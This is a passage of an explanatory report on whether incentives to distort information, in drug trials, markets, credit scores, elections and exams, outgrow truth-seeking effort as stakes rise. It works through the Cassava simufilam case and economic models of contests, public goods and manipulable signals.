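# Do incentives to distort information outgrow truth-seeking effort as stakes rise?

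## What does it mean for distortion to grow faster than truth-seeking?

People make many decisions using information that someone has a reason to distort. Investors read company accounts, doctors read drug trials, shoppers read star ratings, voters read claims about candidates, and any of them may ask an AI system. When more money or power depends on what these people believe, there is more to gain from misleading them and also more to gain from finding out what is true. Whether distortion or truth-seeking grows faster in response is an open question, and the answer may differ between markets, rating systems, politics and AI.

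Simufilam, an experimental Alzheimer's drug, drew both responses. It was the main product of Cassava Sciences, so the company's value depended on the drug's trial results. In May 2020 Cassava announced that a trial in 64 patients had missed its main goal, and its share price fell from $7.61 to $1.63 in a day. A professor who had co-invented the drug then re-tested the stored samples of spinal fluid. In September the company announced that simufilam had improved every biomarker (a measurable sign of disease) in those samples, and it then raised more than $260 million. These figures come from *Complaint* (2024), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, filed against the company. The SEC alleged that the professor had received data that let him work out which treatment group about a third of the patients were in. It also alleged that Cassava's headline memory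 result left out 40% of the patients tested, and that across the full group the patients on placebo had improved most.

The same money drew in people looking for faults. In August 2021 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, received a petition to halt the trials. The scientists behind it found Cassava's published work suspicious and were also short sellers, who had bet on the share price falling, according to the website Securities Lawyer 101. Cassava later sued a group of short sellers for defamation and accused them of a "short and distort" campaign, Clinical Trials Arena reported. The company settled with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for $40 million without admitting or denying the allegations, the SEC (2024) announced. Federal prosecutors charged the professor with crimes, then permanently dropped every charge in October 2025, after the court had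 picked a jury. Dykema (2025), the law firm that defended him, called this a complete vindication. Meanwhile two much larger trials, in 804 and 1,125 patients, failed, and Cassava ended its Alzheimer's programme, Psychiatric Times (2026) reported.

One intuition about such cases is that money attracts liars. A company that would earn ten times as much from a flattering result can justify spending ten times as much to get one. Patients and insurers gain from an accurate result, but they are many and scattered, and each can benefit from it without paying for it.

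The opposing intuition is that higher stakes also increase the effort to catch false claims. When more money is at stake, short sellers, competitors, lawyers and journalists have more to gain by exposing a false claim. Regulators also watch a drug that millions may take more closely than one for a few hundred people.

Researchers have offered evidence for both intuitions. Rohanifar, Ahmed and Sultana argue in *Prediction markets allow the powerful to buy truth* that large anonymous traders and political insiders manufacture consensus in markets where people bet on events, and that news outlets and chatbots then report the prices as fact. Some economists argue nearly the opposite, that would-be manipulators make these prices more accurate by losing money to better-informed traders. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied who exposes fraud in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, which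 covers every reported fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, the media and industry regulators exposed more of it than the obvious watchdogs did, and money made people significantly more likely to come forward. Reputation motivated people much less, except for journalists working on large cases.

### The terms

The *stakes* are the total value, to all parties, of the decisions people base on a belief, price, rating or answer. For simufilam, they include shareholders' money and the health and savings of everyone who might have taken the drug, so they are larger than anything Cassava could have earned.

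*Distortion*, which this report also calls "manipulation", is effort spent to move a belief or signal toward a chosen value whether or not that value is true. It includes more than lying. *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models* (Moldoveanu and Baum, 2026) lists omission, colouring and deliberate vagueness alongside fabrication. *Correction*, or truth-seeking effort, is effort spent to find the truth or to undo a distortion.

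Because these definitions depend on purpose, a competitor's attack on a product need not count as correction. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) gives the example of two antidepressants, Effexor and Prozac. Effexor beat Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, but in one of the three trials with other funding. Oostrom also found that the tilt toward the funder's drug was proportionally about twice as large in comparisons between trials funded by different drug companies as in comparisons between company trials and government or academic ones. A rival's funding often produces a distortion in the opposite direction. A reader who sees both may be able to cancel some of the bias, but neither firm profits from showing that the better drug is its rival's.

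A *signal* is anything people observe and use to infer something hidden, such as a share price, a star rating or a trial result. Its *informativeness* is how much it reduces uncertainty about the hidden thing. For example, an inert drug has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial by luck and a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two, according to *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026), written when both held senior posts at the FDA. If one candidate drug in ten works and a working drug passes a trial nine times out of ten, a single pass raises the probability that the drug works from 10% to 80%, and two passes raise it to about 99%. But if manufacturers find ways to get inert drugs through a trial 10% of the time instead of 2.5%, a single pass raises the probability only to 50%, so a doctor should trust the announcement much less even though its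 wording is the same.

### Incentive, effort, effect and accuracy

People who argue about whether high stakes corrupt information often conflate the incentive to distort it, the effort people put into distorting it, the effect of that effort on the signal, and the accuracy of the final decision. Each of these can change without the others.

The incentive to distort results can persist while its effect shrinks. From 2005, many leading medical journals refused to publish a trial unless the researchers had registered it before enrolling patients. Companies could still profit from a good result, but Oostrom found that the advantage a drug gained from its maker's sponsorship was significantly smaller afterwards. Reporting laws and professional norms also changed in those years, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

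The effect of distortion can also be out of proportion to the effort behind it. Oostrom used 509 published trials of psychiatric drugs to compare how the same drugs performed against the same alternatives with and without the maker's involvement. Drugs looked 49% more effective when the maker was involved. Differences in dosage, trial length or the patients enrolled explained little of the gap. Unpublished trials seem to matter far more. Adding them back removes between half and nine-tenths of the gap, though this relies on strong assumptions about how many exist and what they found. Withholding a disappointing trial costs almost nothing, so a large change in the published evidence need not reflect a large budget for distortion.

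A distorted signal may also leave decisions unchanged. Oostrom points out that if doctors and regulators already account for who funded a trial, changing the funding would not affect approvals or prescriptions. There is some evidence that doctors discount company-funded trials, though how fully is unclear. Oostrom roughly estimates that a full discount would be associated with 10% fewer approvals of psychiatric drugs and 8 to 18% fewer prescriptions.

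Distortion and accuracy can therefore rise together. Under the assumptions above, suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 candidate drugs work. With one trial each, the regulator approves 225 inert drugs and rejects 100 good ones, for a total of 325 mistakes. Then the market for these drugs grows tenfold. Manufacturers work harder to produce favorable results, and an inert drug's chance of passing a trial doubles to 5%. The regulator, with more at risk, requires each drug to pass two trials. It now approves about 23 inert drugs and rejects 190 good ones. The total falls by a third, to about 213 mistakes, even though each trial is less reliable.

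That arithmetic assumes the two trials are independent, which is generous when one company runs both. Prasad and Makary made a related argument for requiring only one trial. They said that several studies can mislead as easily as one if the comparison drug is poor or the statistical plan was written after the results, and that reviewers can examine a single trial more closely. US practice has been moving that way for some time. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that since 2017 the most common number of studies behind a new approval has been one. The FDA's revised draft guidance of June 2026 treats one trial plus supporting evidence as the default, according to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), though the company must generally show that the trial is "highly persuasive" or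 that the supporting evidence is strong. The European Medicines Agency's leadership argued in September against a "rigid, default position", according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*. With fewer trials, more money is at stake in each one, and whether approvals get better or worse depends on whether scrutiny of each trial increases enough to match.

People can also check more and end up less well informed. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025) models a sender who designs a public signal and receivers who can pay to verify the facts themselves. Making verification cheaper can lead receivers to check more often and still leave them worse informed, because the sender's best response is to stop putting any information into the public signal, and the extra checks do not make up for the loss. The result holds for a particular range of costs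 and for receivers who need similar amounts of evidence before they act, so it shows only that this outcome is possible.

Finally, accuracy is specific to each decision. Simufilam never reached the market, so the decision that mattered most to patients was correct. But investors who bought shares because of the September 2020 announcement made a different decision with worse information.

### Growth as elasticity

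Economists compare rates of growth with elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Suppose that the stakes rise tenfold, that spending on distortion also rises tenfold, and that spending on checking rises threefold. Distortion then has an elasticity of 1, because it has grown in exact proportion to the stakes. For checking, the elasticity is the logarithm of 3 divided by the logarithm of 10, about 0.48, so each 1% rise in the stakes brings roughly 0.48% more checking. If both sides start at $1 million and the elasticities stay the same, the gap widens quickly:

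| Stakes | Spending on distortion | Spending on checking | Distortion per dollar of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1.00 |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $3 million | $3.33 |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $9 million | $11.11 |

The last column doesn't show which side prevails, because a dollar of checking may well do more than a dollar of distortion. A single decisive test can undo a long campaign. If a dollar of checking does five times as much, the checkers in this example are still ahead when the stakes are $1 billion, with the equivalent of $15 million against $10 million. At $10 billion they are behind, with $45 million against $100 million. A constant advantage like this raises the stakes at which distortion overtakes checking, but doesn't prevent this. An advantage that grows with the stakes could prevent it, for instance if one published rebuttal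 reaches every reader at no further cost.

"Distortion grows faster than truth-seeking" can mean that spending on distortion grows faster, which comparing the elasticities is enough to test. It can also mean that decisions get worse as more depends on them, a stronger claim that requires knowing what the spending achieves. Even if accuracy stays constant, total damage rises with the stakes, so a 5% error rate does ten times as much damage when each error is ten times as harmful.

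### Why the growth rates are hard to measure

People don't report what they spend on misleading others, and the most successful distortion goes unnoticed, so researchers mostly see the failures. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud they miss. The 2001 accounting scandal at Enron, an energy company, brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large US public companies. Those companies then faced new auditors, suspicious journalists and short sellers looking for similar frauds. The study looks at frauds that began before the collapse and came to light after it, and compares their rate among Andersen's former clients with the rate among other companies. If the two groups had been equally dishonest beforehand, as earlier comparisons of auditors suggest, dividing the rate for other companies by the rate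 for Andersen's clients gives the share of fraud that comes out under ordinary scrutiny. For example, if 1% of other companies and 3% of Andersen's clients had been exposed, the share would be a third.

Their best estimate is a third, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. That is probably too high, because even the extra scrutiny must have missed some cases. They estimate that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, using "fraud" loosely for alleged misconduct that mostly ended in settlements.

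The frauds that come to light are not a representative sample. Lawyers look for fraud where a lawsuit would pay, so the dataset behind one of the 2023 measures covers only companies with more than $750 million in assets. Suppose that 10% of both small and large firms cheat, but investigators catch a fifth of the small firms that cheat and half of the large ones. The records will show fraud at 2% of small firms and 5% of large ones. Anyone estimating an elasticity from those records would conclude that cheating rises with the money involved, when only the detection rate does. Criminologists face the same problem when better policing raises the number of recorded crimes.

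Stakes also rarely rise without other things changing. Oostrom measured a larger sponsorship bonus for psychiatric drugs that sold more in their first five years. High expected sales may have led companies to make the results look better, or better-looking results may have increased sales. In financial markets, monitoring tends to weaken as stakes rise. Dyck and colleagues note that detected fraud peaked around the turn of the millennium, in line with earlier research finding that firms start more frauds in booms, when managers gain more from cheating and monitoring is weaker. Attributing the whole rise in distortion to higher stakes would therefore overstate their effect.

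Laboratory experiments avoid part of this difficulty because the experimenter sets the prize and knows the truth, but the prizes are tiny compared with the stakes of a drug launch. The best evidence from outside the laboratory tends to come from shocks like Andersen's collapse, which changed how hard people looked for fraud without changing how much there was to find.

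## Who gains enough from the truth to pay for it?

People who distort information hide their spending, so identifying who has a reason to spend is easier than adding up what they spent. When the people who gain from the truth are as scattered as simufilam's patients, accurate information is a *public good*. People benefit from it whether or not they pay, so they tend to fund too little of it.

### Why voters stay uninformed

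Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, applied this reasoning to elections. Studying the candidates benefits a voter only if their ballot decides the result. Suppose the better party would be worth $10,000 to a voter with a one-in-ten-million chance of casting the deciding vote. Studying is then worth a tenth of a cent. If the stakes rise a hundredfold, it is worth ten cents, still less than the value of the time it takes to read an article. The voter makes no effort in either case, so the elasticity of their truth-seeking is zero. Economists call this choice not to study *rational ignorance*.

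One objection is that, by the same reasoning, rational people would not vote at all. Somin (2006), in *Knowledge about Ignorance*, replied that it is often rational to vote and still irrational to become well informed, because voting takes an hour or so and learning enough to vote well takes far longer. Downs also allowed for exceptions, since some people enjoy following politics and others need information to lobby the government or win over other voters.

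People who want to persuade other voters have a reason to pay for the information those voters hear. Downs observed that they supply only the facts that favour their side, which can mislead voters even when every fact is accurate. Supplying facts costs money, so people with money have more influence than their single vote gives them. An uninformed voter may hear the omitted facts, but only if someone else finds it worthwhile to supply them.

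### Small groups and large ones

The economist Mancur Olson generalised the argument in 1965. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, a dictionary entry on his own theory, explains that if ten people share a benefit equally, a member who works for it alone receives a tenth of what the work produces, and if a million people share it, a millionth. Small groups can therefore organise themselves, but very large ones usually can't. Olson noted that no major country has most of its consumers in an organisation that works mainly for consumers.

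Large groups that do organise usually offer members something that non-members can't have. Medical associations, for example, provide journals, referrals and insurance. A newspaper that pays for its investigations by selling sport and crosswords does something similar. Governments can tax people, which is how the public pays for drug regulators. Olson also argued that when one member of a group has much more at stake than the rest, that member pays for some of the common benefit alone and everyone else enjoys it for free.

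On this argument, lies have an advantage only where the people who gain from them are fewer or better organised than the people who gain from the truth. If a million supporters of a party would all benefit from a false rumour about its opponent, each of them has as little reason to pay for spreading it as each of the opponent's million supporters has to pay for refuting it. A drug company selling its own product does have the advantage. A false claim about a company with one rich competitor may not, because the company and its competitor could both have enough at stake to pay for making their case.

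### Getting paid for the truth

Financial markets give some people a private reward for finding things out. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that this reward can be too large as well as too small. In his example, everyone owns the same rights to next year's corn, 200 units in one state of the world and 80 in the other. Someone who secretly learns that the 200-unit state is coming can sell their rights to the 80 units, which are now worthless, and buy 133 more units for the state that will occur. But if everyone learned the news at once, prices would adjust and each person would end up with the same corn as before. The community would therefore pay nothing for information that a single trader would pay a lot for, because the trader's whole gain is other people's loss.

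The information does become useful to everyone when people can act on it, for instance by investing in something else. Hirshleifer pointed out that an informed trader does best to place a bet first and then publicise the information, so that the price moves. The short sellers who petitioned the FDA about simufilam stood to gain in this way.

Speculation is a limited way to pay for the truth. Traders can't bet more than they can raise, and they have trouble selling their information because anyone can claim to have some. Hirshleifer's example is Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years failing to enforce the patent. Whitney could instead have bet on the price of cotton or of the land that grew it, but many other things also affected those prices. The size of a price movement need not match the value of the discovery behind it. A speculator gains nothing by exposing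 a false claim that moves no traded price, even if the claim harms many people.

Where people disagree strongly, they may spend more on finding the truth than it is worth. Suppose a horse race costs $100 to stage and knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society. An owner who expects to win $90 in bets won't stage it alone, but several such owners, each sure of their own horse, will split the cost. Higher stakes could therefore bring a lot of research into questions people bet on and none into questions that matter more.

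### Why prices can't reveal everything

Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, found a further limit. If a share price already reflected everything anyone had discovered about the company, traders who paid for research would do no better than traders who just looked at the price, so they would stop paying. The price would then reflect no research, and research would become profitable again. A price therefore can't be fully informative as long as information costs something. Grossman and Stiglitz called the result "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices stay wrong by just enough to cover traders' research costs.

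In their model, traders can pay a cost *c* to learn part of an asset's future return. The others watch the price, but random changes in the supply of the asset (noise) keep them from working out exactly what the informed traders know. Traders keep switching from one group to the other until both do equally well. At that point the share of the informed traders' knowledge that the price fails to reveal is

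(e^(2*ac*) − 1) / *n*

where *a* measures how much traders dislike risk and *n* is the variation in returns that research can predict, divided by the variation it can't. If *n* is 1 and *a* times *c* is 0.05, the price reveals about 89% of the variation in what informed traders know. If research costs twice as much, it reveals about 78%.

The formula includes neither the amount of noise nor the overall size of the asset's swings. When noise increases, being informed becomes more profitable, so more traders pay for information, and in the model they offset the extra noise exactly. The same thing happens when the asset's return becomes more variable and *n* stays the same, so the price ends up exactly as informative as before. This exact offset depends on particular assumptions about attitudes to risk and on bell-shaped distributions. The noise in the model is also random, unlike a manipulator's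 trades, which push the price in a chosen direction.

### A contest between distortion and correction

Voters, patients and juries don't usually trade on what they learn. Two sides spend money to persuade them, and this is described well by a model that the economist Gordon Tullock devised in 1980 for people competing over a prize such as a government favour. If one side spends D on distortion and the other spends T on correcting it, the side correcting it wins with probability T/(T + D). If truth-seekers supply a quarter of the total spending, they win a quarter of the time.

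Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009), in *Persuasion as a Contest*, showed when an audience would behave like this. In their model, a court hears evidence from two sides and uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about which side is right. Each side can spend money to produce stronger evidence, and the court compares the strength of the two sides' evidence as a ratio. Tullock's formula follows if the court picks a side at random, with odds equal to its updated belief. It also follows if the court always backs the more probable side but the two parties don't know which way it leaned at the start. If they do know, the contest becomes an auction, which the side with enough evidence is certain to win. In every version the honest side has to spend too, because evidence for the truth also costs money to gather.

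Let V_T be what the truth-seeking side gains if the truth prevails, and V_D what the distorting side gains if it doesn't. The truth-seekers choose their spending, T, to maximise V_T × T/(T + D) − T, where D is the distorters' spending. They stop when another dollar raises their expected gain by one dollar, which happens when V_T × D/(T + D)² = 1. For the distorters, the condition is V_D × T/(T + D)² = 1. Dividing one condition by the other gives D/T = V_D/V_T. Each side therefore spends in proportion to what it could gain, and the truth prevails with probability V_T/(V_T + V_D).

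How often the truth prevails depends only on the ratio of the gain from distortion to the gain from correction. If both gains rise tenfold, both sides spend ten times as much, and the truth prevails as often as before. Spending on distortion and spending on correction each have an elasticity of 1 with respect to the stakes.

The ratio itself depends on *capture*, the share of the stakes that one party can keep for itself if its side prevails. Suppose that a distorter would gain 10 from a false belief and that the truth would benefit other people by 100 in total:

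| Who receives the 100 | V_T | Correction spending | Distortion spending | Truth prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, 0.1 each | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.098 | 1% |
| One party gets 5, many others share the rest | 5 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 33% |
| One party gets all of it | 100 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 91% |

When 1,000 people share the benefit, V_T is only 0.1, because each gains from what the others spend and stops contributing once the total reaches what one person would have paid alone. In the middle row, the party that gains 5 pays for everything, as in Olson's account, so a single insurer or competitor with a twentieth of the benefit can raise the truth's chances from 1% to 33%. If the distorter's gain of 10 were split among 100 people, they would have the same problem, and the truth would prevail half the time even with its benefit split among 1,000.

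The distorter in the top row wins 99% of the time and spends less than 1% of what it stands to gain, because hardly anyone opposes it.

### When higher stakes do change the odds

Stakes can rise because each person has more to lose or because more people are affected, and the two have very different effects in the model. If a false claim reaches 10,000 people instead of 1,000, the distorter's gain might rise from 10 to 100. Each listener still gains only 0.1 from the truth, so the probability that the truth prevails falls from 1% to 0.1%.

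Raising the stakes more for one side can also discourage the other. Suppose a single truth-seeker stands to gain 100 while the distorter's gain rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. The truth-seeker spends 8.3, then 25, then 8.3 again, as its chance of success falls from 91% to 50% to 9%. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013), a review of contests between unequal rivals, notes the same tendency for a losing party to give up as its opponent gains more from winning.

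Many correction budgets, such as a regulator's annual funding or a volunteer's free evenings, may stay the same whatever a particular lie is worth. If correction spending is fixed at T₀, the distorter's best choice is to spend √(V_D × T₀) − T₀, and the truth prevails with probability √(T₀/V_D). Quadrupling the stakes then halves the truth's chances. The distorter's spending grows more slowly than the stakes once they are large, but the checkers' spending doesn't grow at all. If instead the distorter's spending is capped, perhaps by a legal limit or a shortage of cash, the truth's chances improve as the stakes rise.

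| Gain to the side that can adjust | Correction fixed at 1 | Correction grows with the square root of the stakes | Distortion fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 | 25% | 35% | 75% |
| 100 | 10% | 22% | 90% |

The percentages are the probability that the truth prevails. In the middle column, the correction budget rises with the stakes, from 1 to 2 to 5, but the probability still falls. To keep it constant, the correction budget has to grow in proportion to what the distorter can gain.

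A fixed budget does deter small attacks. With T₀ = 1, an attack isn't worthwhile for anyone who would gain 1 or less. If distortion also has a start-up cost F, such as the cost of building a network of fake accounts, an attack is worthwhile only if V_D is greater than (√T₀ + √F)². For T₀ = 1 and F = 4, that threshold is 9. When the gain is slightly below 9, no one attacks and the truth always prevails. When it is slightly above 9, a distorter pays the start-up cost, spends about 2 more, and wins about two times out of three. A source of information may therefore have a spotless record at low stakes only because no one has tried to distort it, and then fail most of the time after a small increase in the stakes.

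A strong opponent raises the stakes at which distortion becomes profitable, but doesn't remove that threshold. In the earlier case where one party keeps the whole benefit of 100, the distorter's expected profit before start-up costs is only 0.08, so a start-up cost of 1 deters it. If both sides' gains grow slightly more than twelvefold, distortion becomes profitable again.

The neutral result also assumes that money works equally well for both sides at every scale. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues analysed contests in which one side's spending has steeper diminishing returns. Suppose that distorters must spend four times as much to double the weight of their message, that correctors need only spend twice as much, and that both sides would gain the same amount from winning. The truth prevails 50% of the time when that amount is 2, 67% when it is 9 and 75% when it is 24. If correction has the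 diminishing returns instead, the figures are 50%, 33% and 25%. Either case seems possible, since audiences may tire of a repeated slogan and a tenth replication of an experiment adds less than the second did.

Skaperdas and Vaidya also worked out a version in which money only raises each side's chance of finding one piece of convincing evidence. That chance can't exceed 100%, so once the stakes are high enough that both sides are nearly sure to find something, extra spending stops mattering and the odds move toward even, no matter which side has more to gain.

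### What the model leaves out

In the simplest contest, a dollar buys as much persuasion for a lie as for the truth. Skaperdas and Vaidya added a term that gives the accurate side stronger evidence for the same money. *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle* (Hirshleifer and Osborne, 2001) similarly models lawsuits whose outcome depends on the defendant's true degree of fault as well as on both sides' efforts. If a dollar spent on the truth counts for four spent on a lie, the 1% in the earlier example becomes 4% and the 91% becomes 98%. With a fixed correction budget, the same advantage doubles the truth's chances, but quadrupling the stakes cancels that gain. Effort that persuades only when the claim is true, such as a public test that anyone can repeat, would be worth much more, because no amount of spending on it would help a distorter.

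The model also has no penalties, and adding them can make the distorters who are not deterred spend more. Take a distorter who would gain 16 against a correction budget of 1. With no penalty, it spends 3 and the truth prevails 25% of the time. If it must pay a fine of 9 whenever the truth prevails, distortion is still profitable but losing is more expensive, so it spends 4 and the truth prevails only 20% of the time. The fine has to exceed about 56, or three and a half times the gain, before the distorter gives up. If the gain is 100, the fine has to be about 24 times as large as the gain, because distorters with that much at stake are rarely caught when the correction budget is fixed. A regulator who spends part of the fines on checking would offset some of this effect.

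Losing a good reputation is another kind of penalty. Downs thought that political parties had to avoid becoming known as dishonest, because voters abandon parties they can't rely on. The more people expect to deal with the same audience again, the more this penalty restrains them. It does little to stop an anonymous account or a company that will fail unless its next announcement succeeds.

The audience in Skaperdas and Vaidya's model doesn't consider who produced the evidence or how much they spent on it. Skaperdas and Vaidya defended this assumption as realistic for courts and for busy people looking at advertisements. Real audiences sometimes do better. Doctors, for example, partly discount trials funded by a drug's maker, and audiences may also trust a signal less when they know that more people are manipulating it. Suspicion reduces what a distorter can gain, but it also makes honest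 evidence less persuasive, so truth-seekers get a lower return on their spending.

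## Do signals tell us less when more depends on them?

In the contests described so far, two sides try to persuade an audience, but often there is only one. A credit score, an exam result and the text of a website all come from someone who wants a loan, a college place or a high search ranking. Usually nobody supplies evidence against them, so the audience can only decide how much to trust what it sees.

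Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, modelled such cases by assuming that people differ in two ways. A person's *natural action* is what they would do if nobody were judging them, such as how reliably a borrower would pay bills if no lender kept records. Their *gaming ability* is how easily they can raise their score above what that action would earn, for example by opening and closing accounts at the right times. A lender wants to know the natural action but sees only a score that reflects both.

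When a high score brings a small reward, few people bother to game it, so differences between scores mostly reflect natural behaviour. When the reward is large, the people who can game the score most easily raise theirs the most. High scores then reflect gaming ability more and natural behaviour less. Making the score easier to manipulate has the same effect.

The extra stakes can come from new users of the signal. Frankel and Kartik found that showing people's actions to additional observers can leave the existing observers worse informed. For example, if landlords start checking credit scores, borrowers have another reason to game them, and lenders may learn less from the scores.

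### How much information survives

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, used a simple version in which a person's score is

x = η + mβγ

Here *x* is the score that the lender sees, η (eta) is the natural action and γ (gamma) is gaming ability. The weight β (beta) is how much the lender's assessment rises when the score rises by one point. *m* stands for whatever makes everyone game more, either higher stakes or a score that is easier to manipulate.

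The formula follows from a borrower weighing costs against benefits. Suppose each point on the lender's assessment is worth *m* to the borrower, and raising the score *d* points above its natural level costs d²/(2γ). One more point on the score is then worth mβ and costs d/γ. The borrower raises the score until these are equal, at d = mβγ.

If η and γ are independent and each has a variance of 1, the variance of the score *x* is 1 + (mβ)². Natural behaviour, η, accounts for 1/(1 + (mβ)²) of that variance. When mβ is 0, nobody games and the share is 100%. It falls to 80% when mβ is 0.5, 50% when mβ is 1 and 20% when mβ is 2.

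Lenders who notice this will give the score less weight, which in turn makes gaming less worthwhile. With these variances, the most accurate weight happens to equal the share of the variation that is real. The adjustment therefore stops when β and the share are the same number, which Frankel and Kartik call a fixed point:

| Stakes (*m*) | Weight on the score (β) | Share of variation that reflects natural behaviour | Spending on gaming (1 at stakes of 2) |
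|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 0.8 | 80% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 20% | 4 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 10% | 9 |

The lenders' caution helps a great deal. If they had kept β at 1, only about 1% of the variation would be real at stakes of 10.

Spending on gaming grows faster than the stakes at first, while lenders still trust the score. Once the stakes pass 2, spending grows more slowly than the stakes, and its elasticity falls toward two-thirds. The score still keeps losing information. Decisions can get worse even when distortion doesn't outgrow the stakes, because nobody in this model spends anything on correction.

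This is a version of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once someone relies on them "for control purposes". People usually repeat the law as a warning that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. In the model, the measure gets worse gradually, at a rate that depends on how much people differ in their ability to game it.

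The loss also depends on what the audience wants to know. Someone who prepares well for an entrance exam may also prepare well for later courses, so a college may value some of what looks like gaming. Frankel and Kartik analysed a user who cares about both traits. In their formula, if η and γ are independent and *m* is 1, a user who puts more than about 38% of the weight on gaming ability should react more strongly to the score than the fixed point implies.

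### When higher stakes leave a signal intact

The answer is more hopeful in an older model. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that education could tell employers who is able even if it taught nothing, as long as it cost able people less. In a version from the textbook chapter *Signalling*, a worker of ability *a* produces *a* and pays 8s/a for *s* units of education. Suppose that some workers have ability 2, others have ability 5, and employers pay each worker what they expect that worker to produce. Being taken for an abler worker then raises pay by 3. One unit of education costs the less able workers 4 and the abler workers 1.6, so only the abler workers buy it, and employers can tell the two groups apart.

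If everything the workers produce doubles in value, the pay rise becomes 6, and one unit of education no longer deters the less able. But if employers start to expect slightly more than 1.5 units, education would cost the less able more than 6 and the more able only about 2.4. Employers could then tell the groups apart again, so higher stakes would make the signal more expensive but no less informative.

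Spence assumed that the cost of a signal depends only on the trait employers care about and falls as that trait rises, a condition economists call *single crossing*. Two equally able workers therefore face the same cost. Frankel and Kartik let people with the same natural action (η) differ in gaming ability (γ), so a high score can come from either. If everyone had the same γ, gaming would raise every score by the same amount, and a lender could subtract that amount to recover η exactly, however high the stakes were. Borrowers would still waste effort on gaming, but they wouldn't mislead anyone.

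A signal can lose information even when everyone is equally able to game it. Many exams have a maximum mark, and when the stakes are high enough, students of different abilities may all reach it. Frankel and Kartik found that information can disappear this way even when students differ only in the trait the college cares about.

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, studied yes-or-no decisions and also found that errors arise because some people can game the signal more than others. Suppose a college wants every applicant whose uncoached exam score would be at least 70. A place is valuable enough that richer applicants will add up to 20 points through coaching, and poorer applicants up to 10. A cut-off of 90 sorts the richer applicants correctly but turns away poorer ones who would have scored between 70 and 80 uncoached. A cut-off of 80 sorts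 the poorer applicants correctly but admits richer ones who would have scored between 60 and 70. Any single cut-off leads to mistakes, even if the college knows exactly how much each group can add.

If each extra point of coaching costs an applicant as much as the last and a place becomes twice as valuable, the two groups can add 40 and 20 points. The range in which the college makes mistakes then widens from 10 points to 20. Paying for poorer applicants' coaching would narrow that range, but Hu and colleagues found cases in which such a subsidy leaves both groups worse off and benefits only the institution.

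### Reacting less than looks best

People who use a gamed signal can make it more informative by committing to give it less weight. In Frankel and Kartik's example, *m* is 1 and the adjustment described above ends at a weight of about 0.7. A lender who instead commits to a weight of about 0.6 makes better decisions overall.

The more exact weights are 0.68 and 0.59. On a scale where the lender's average squared error is 100 if it ignores the score, taking the score at face value, with a weight of 1, is no better, because gaming adds as much error as the score removes. At 0.68 the error is 32, all from the muddling of the score. Moving to 0.59 reduces gaming, which lowers the error from muddling to 26, but the lender now reacts too weakly to the scores it sees, which adds 3, for a total of 29. Close to the fixed point, the error from reacting too weakly grows with the square of the change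 in weight, so a small reduction adds almost no error, while the benefit from less gaming is roughly proportional to the change.

An improvement from 32 to 29 is modest, and Frankel and Kartik proved that the error grows with the stakes even if the user always chooses the best weight. Committing to a lower weight can help much more when those best at gaming the signal tend to have the least of the quality the user wants. Frankel and Kartik think this is plausible for online sellers, since a seller unscrupulous enough to buy fake reviews may also cut corners on the product. In the extreme case, the fixed point is almost as bad as ignoring the signal, while committing to a lower weight gives almost perfect decisions.

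Such a promise is hard to keep. Once borrowers expect a weight of 0.59, they game less and the scores become more reliable, so a lender looking at the new data would do best to raise the weight to 0.74. If it does, borrowers will learn to expect the higher weight and game more.

When there are many lenders, no single lender can make the promise work. Borrowers decide how much to game their scores by looking at lenders as a whole, so one bank among a hundred that reacts less has almost no effect on the scores it receives. It just makes worse loans than its competitors. Cleaner data would be a public good for all banks. Frankel and Kartik suggest that governments could intervene in such markets, and that collusion could have the same effect. They also expect college admissions to become less accurate as colleges compete more. A dominant search engine or shopping site is in a better position,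 because websites and sellers game its rules specifically.

Users can also give more weight to signals that are harder to manipulate. A borrower can pay down a card balance before applying for a loan but can't easily acquire a twenty-year credit history, so a credit score designed to account for gaming should rely more on length of history and less on the balance than a score fitted to past data would.

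### Making the signal harder to game

Instead of reacting less to a signal, a regulator can make it harder to manipulate, which lowers *m* even if the stakes stay the same. Medical research offers a test. Researchers usually judge a trial by its *p-value*, the probability that, if the drug did nothing, the result would be at least as strong as the one they saw. They call a result significant when this is below 5%. A drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of getting a significant result in its favor by luck, but this rises to about 22% if researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes and choose the best one afterwards. Adjusting the analysis or choosing among results until something is significant is called *p-hacking*.

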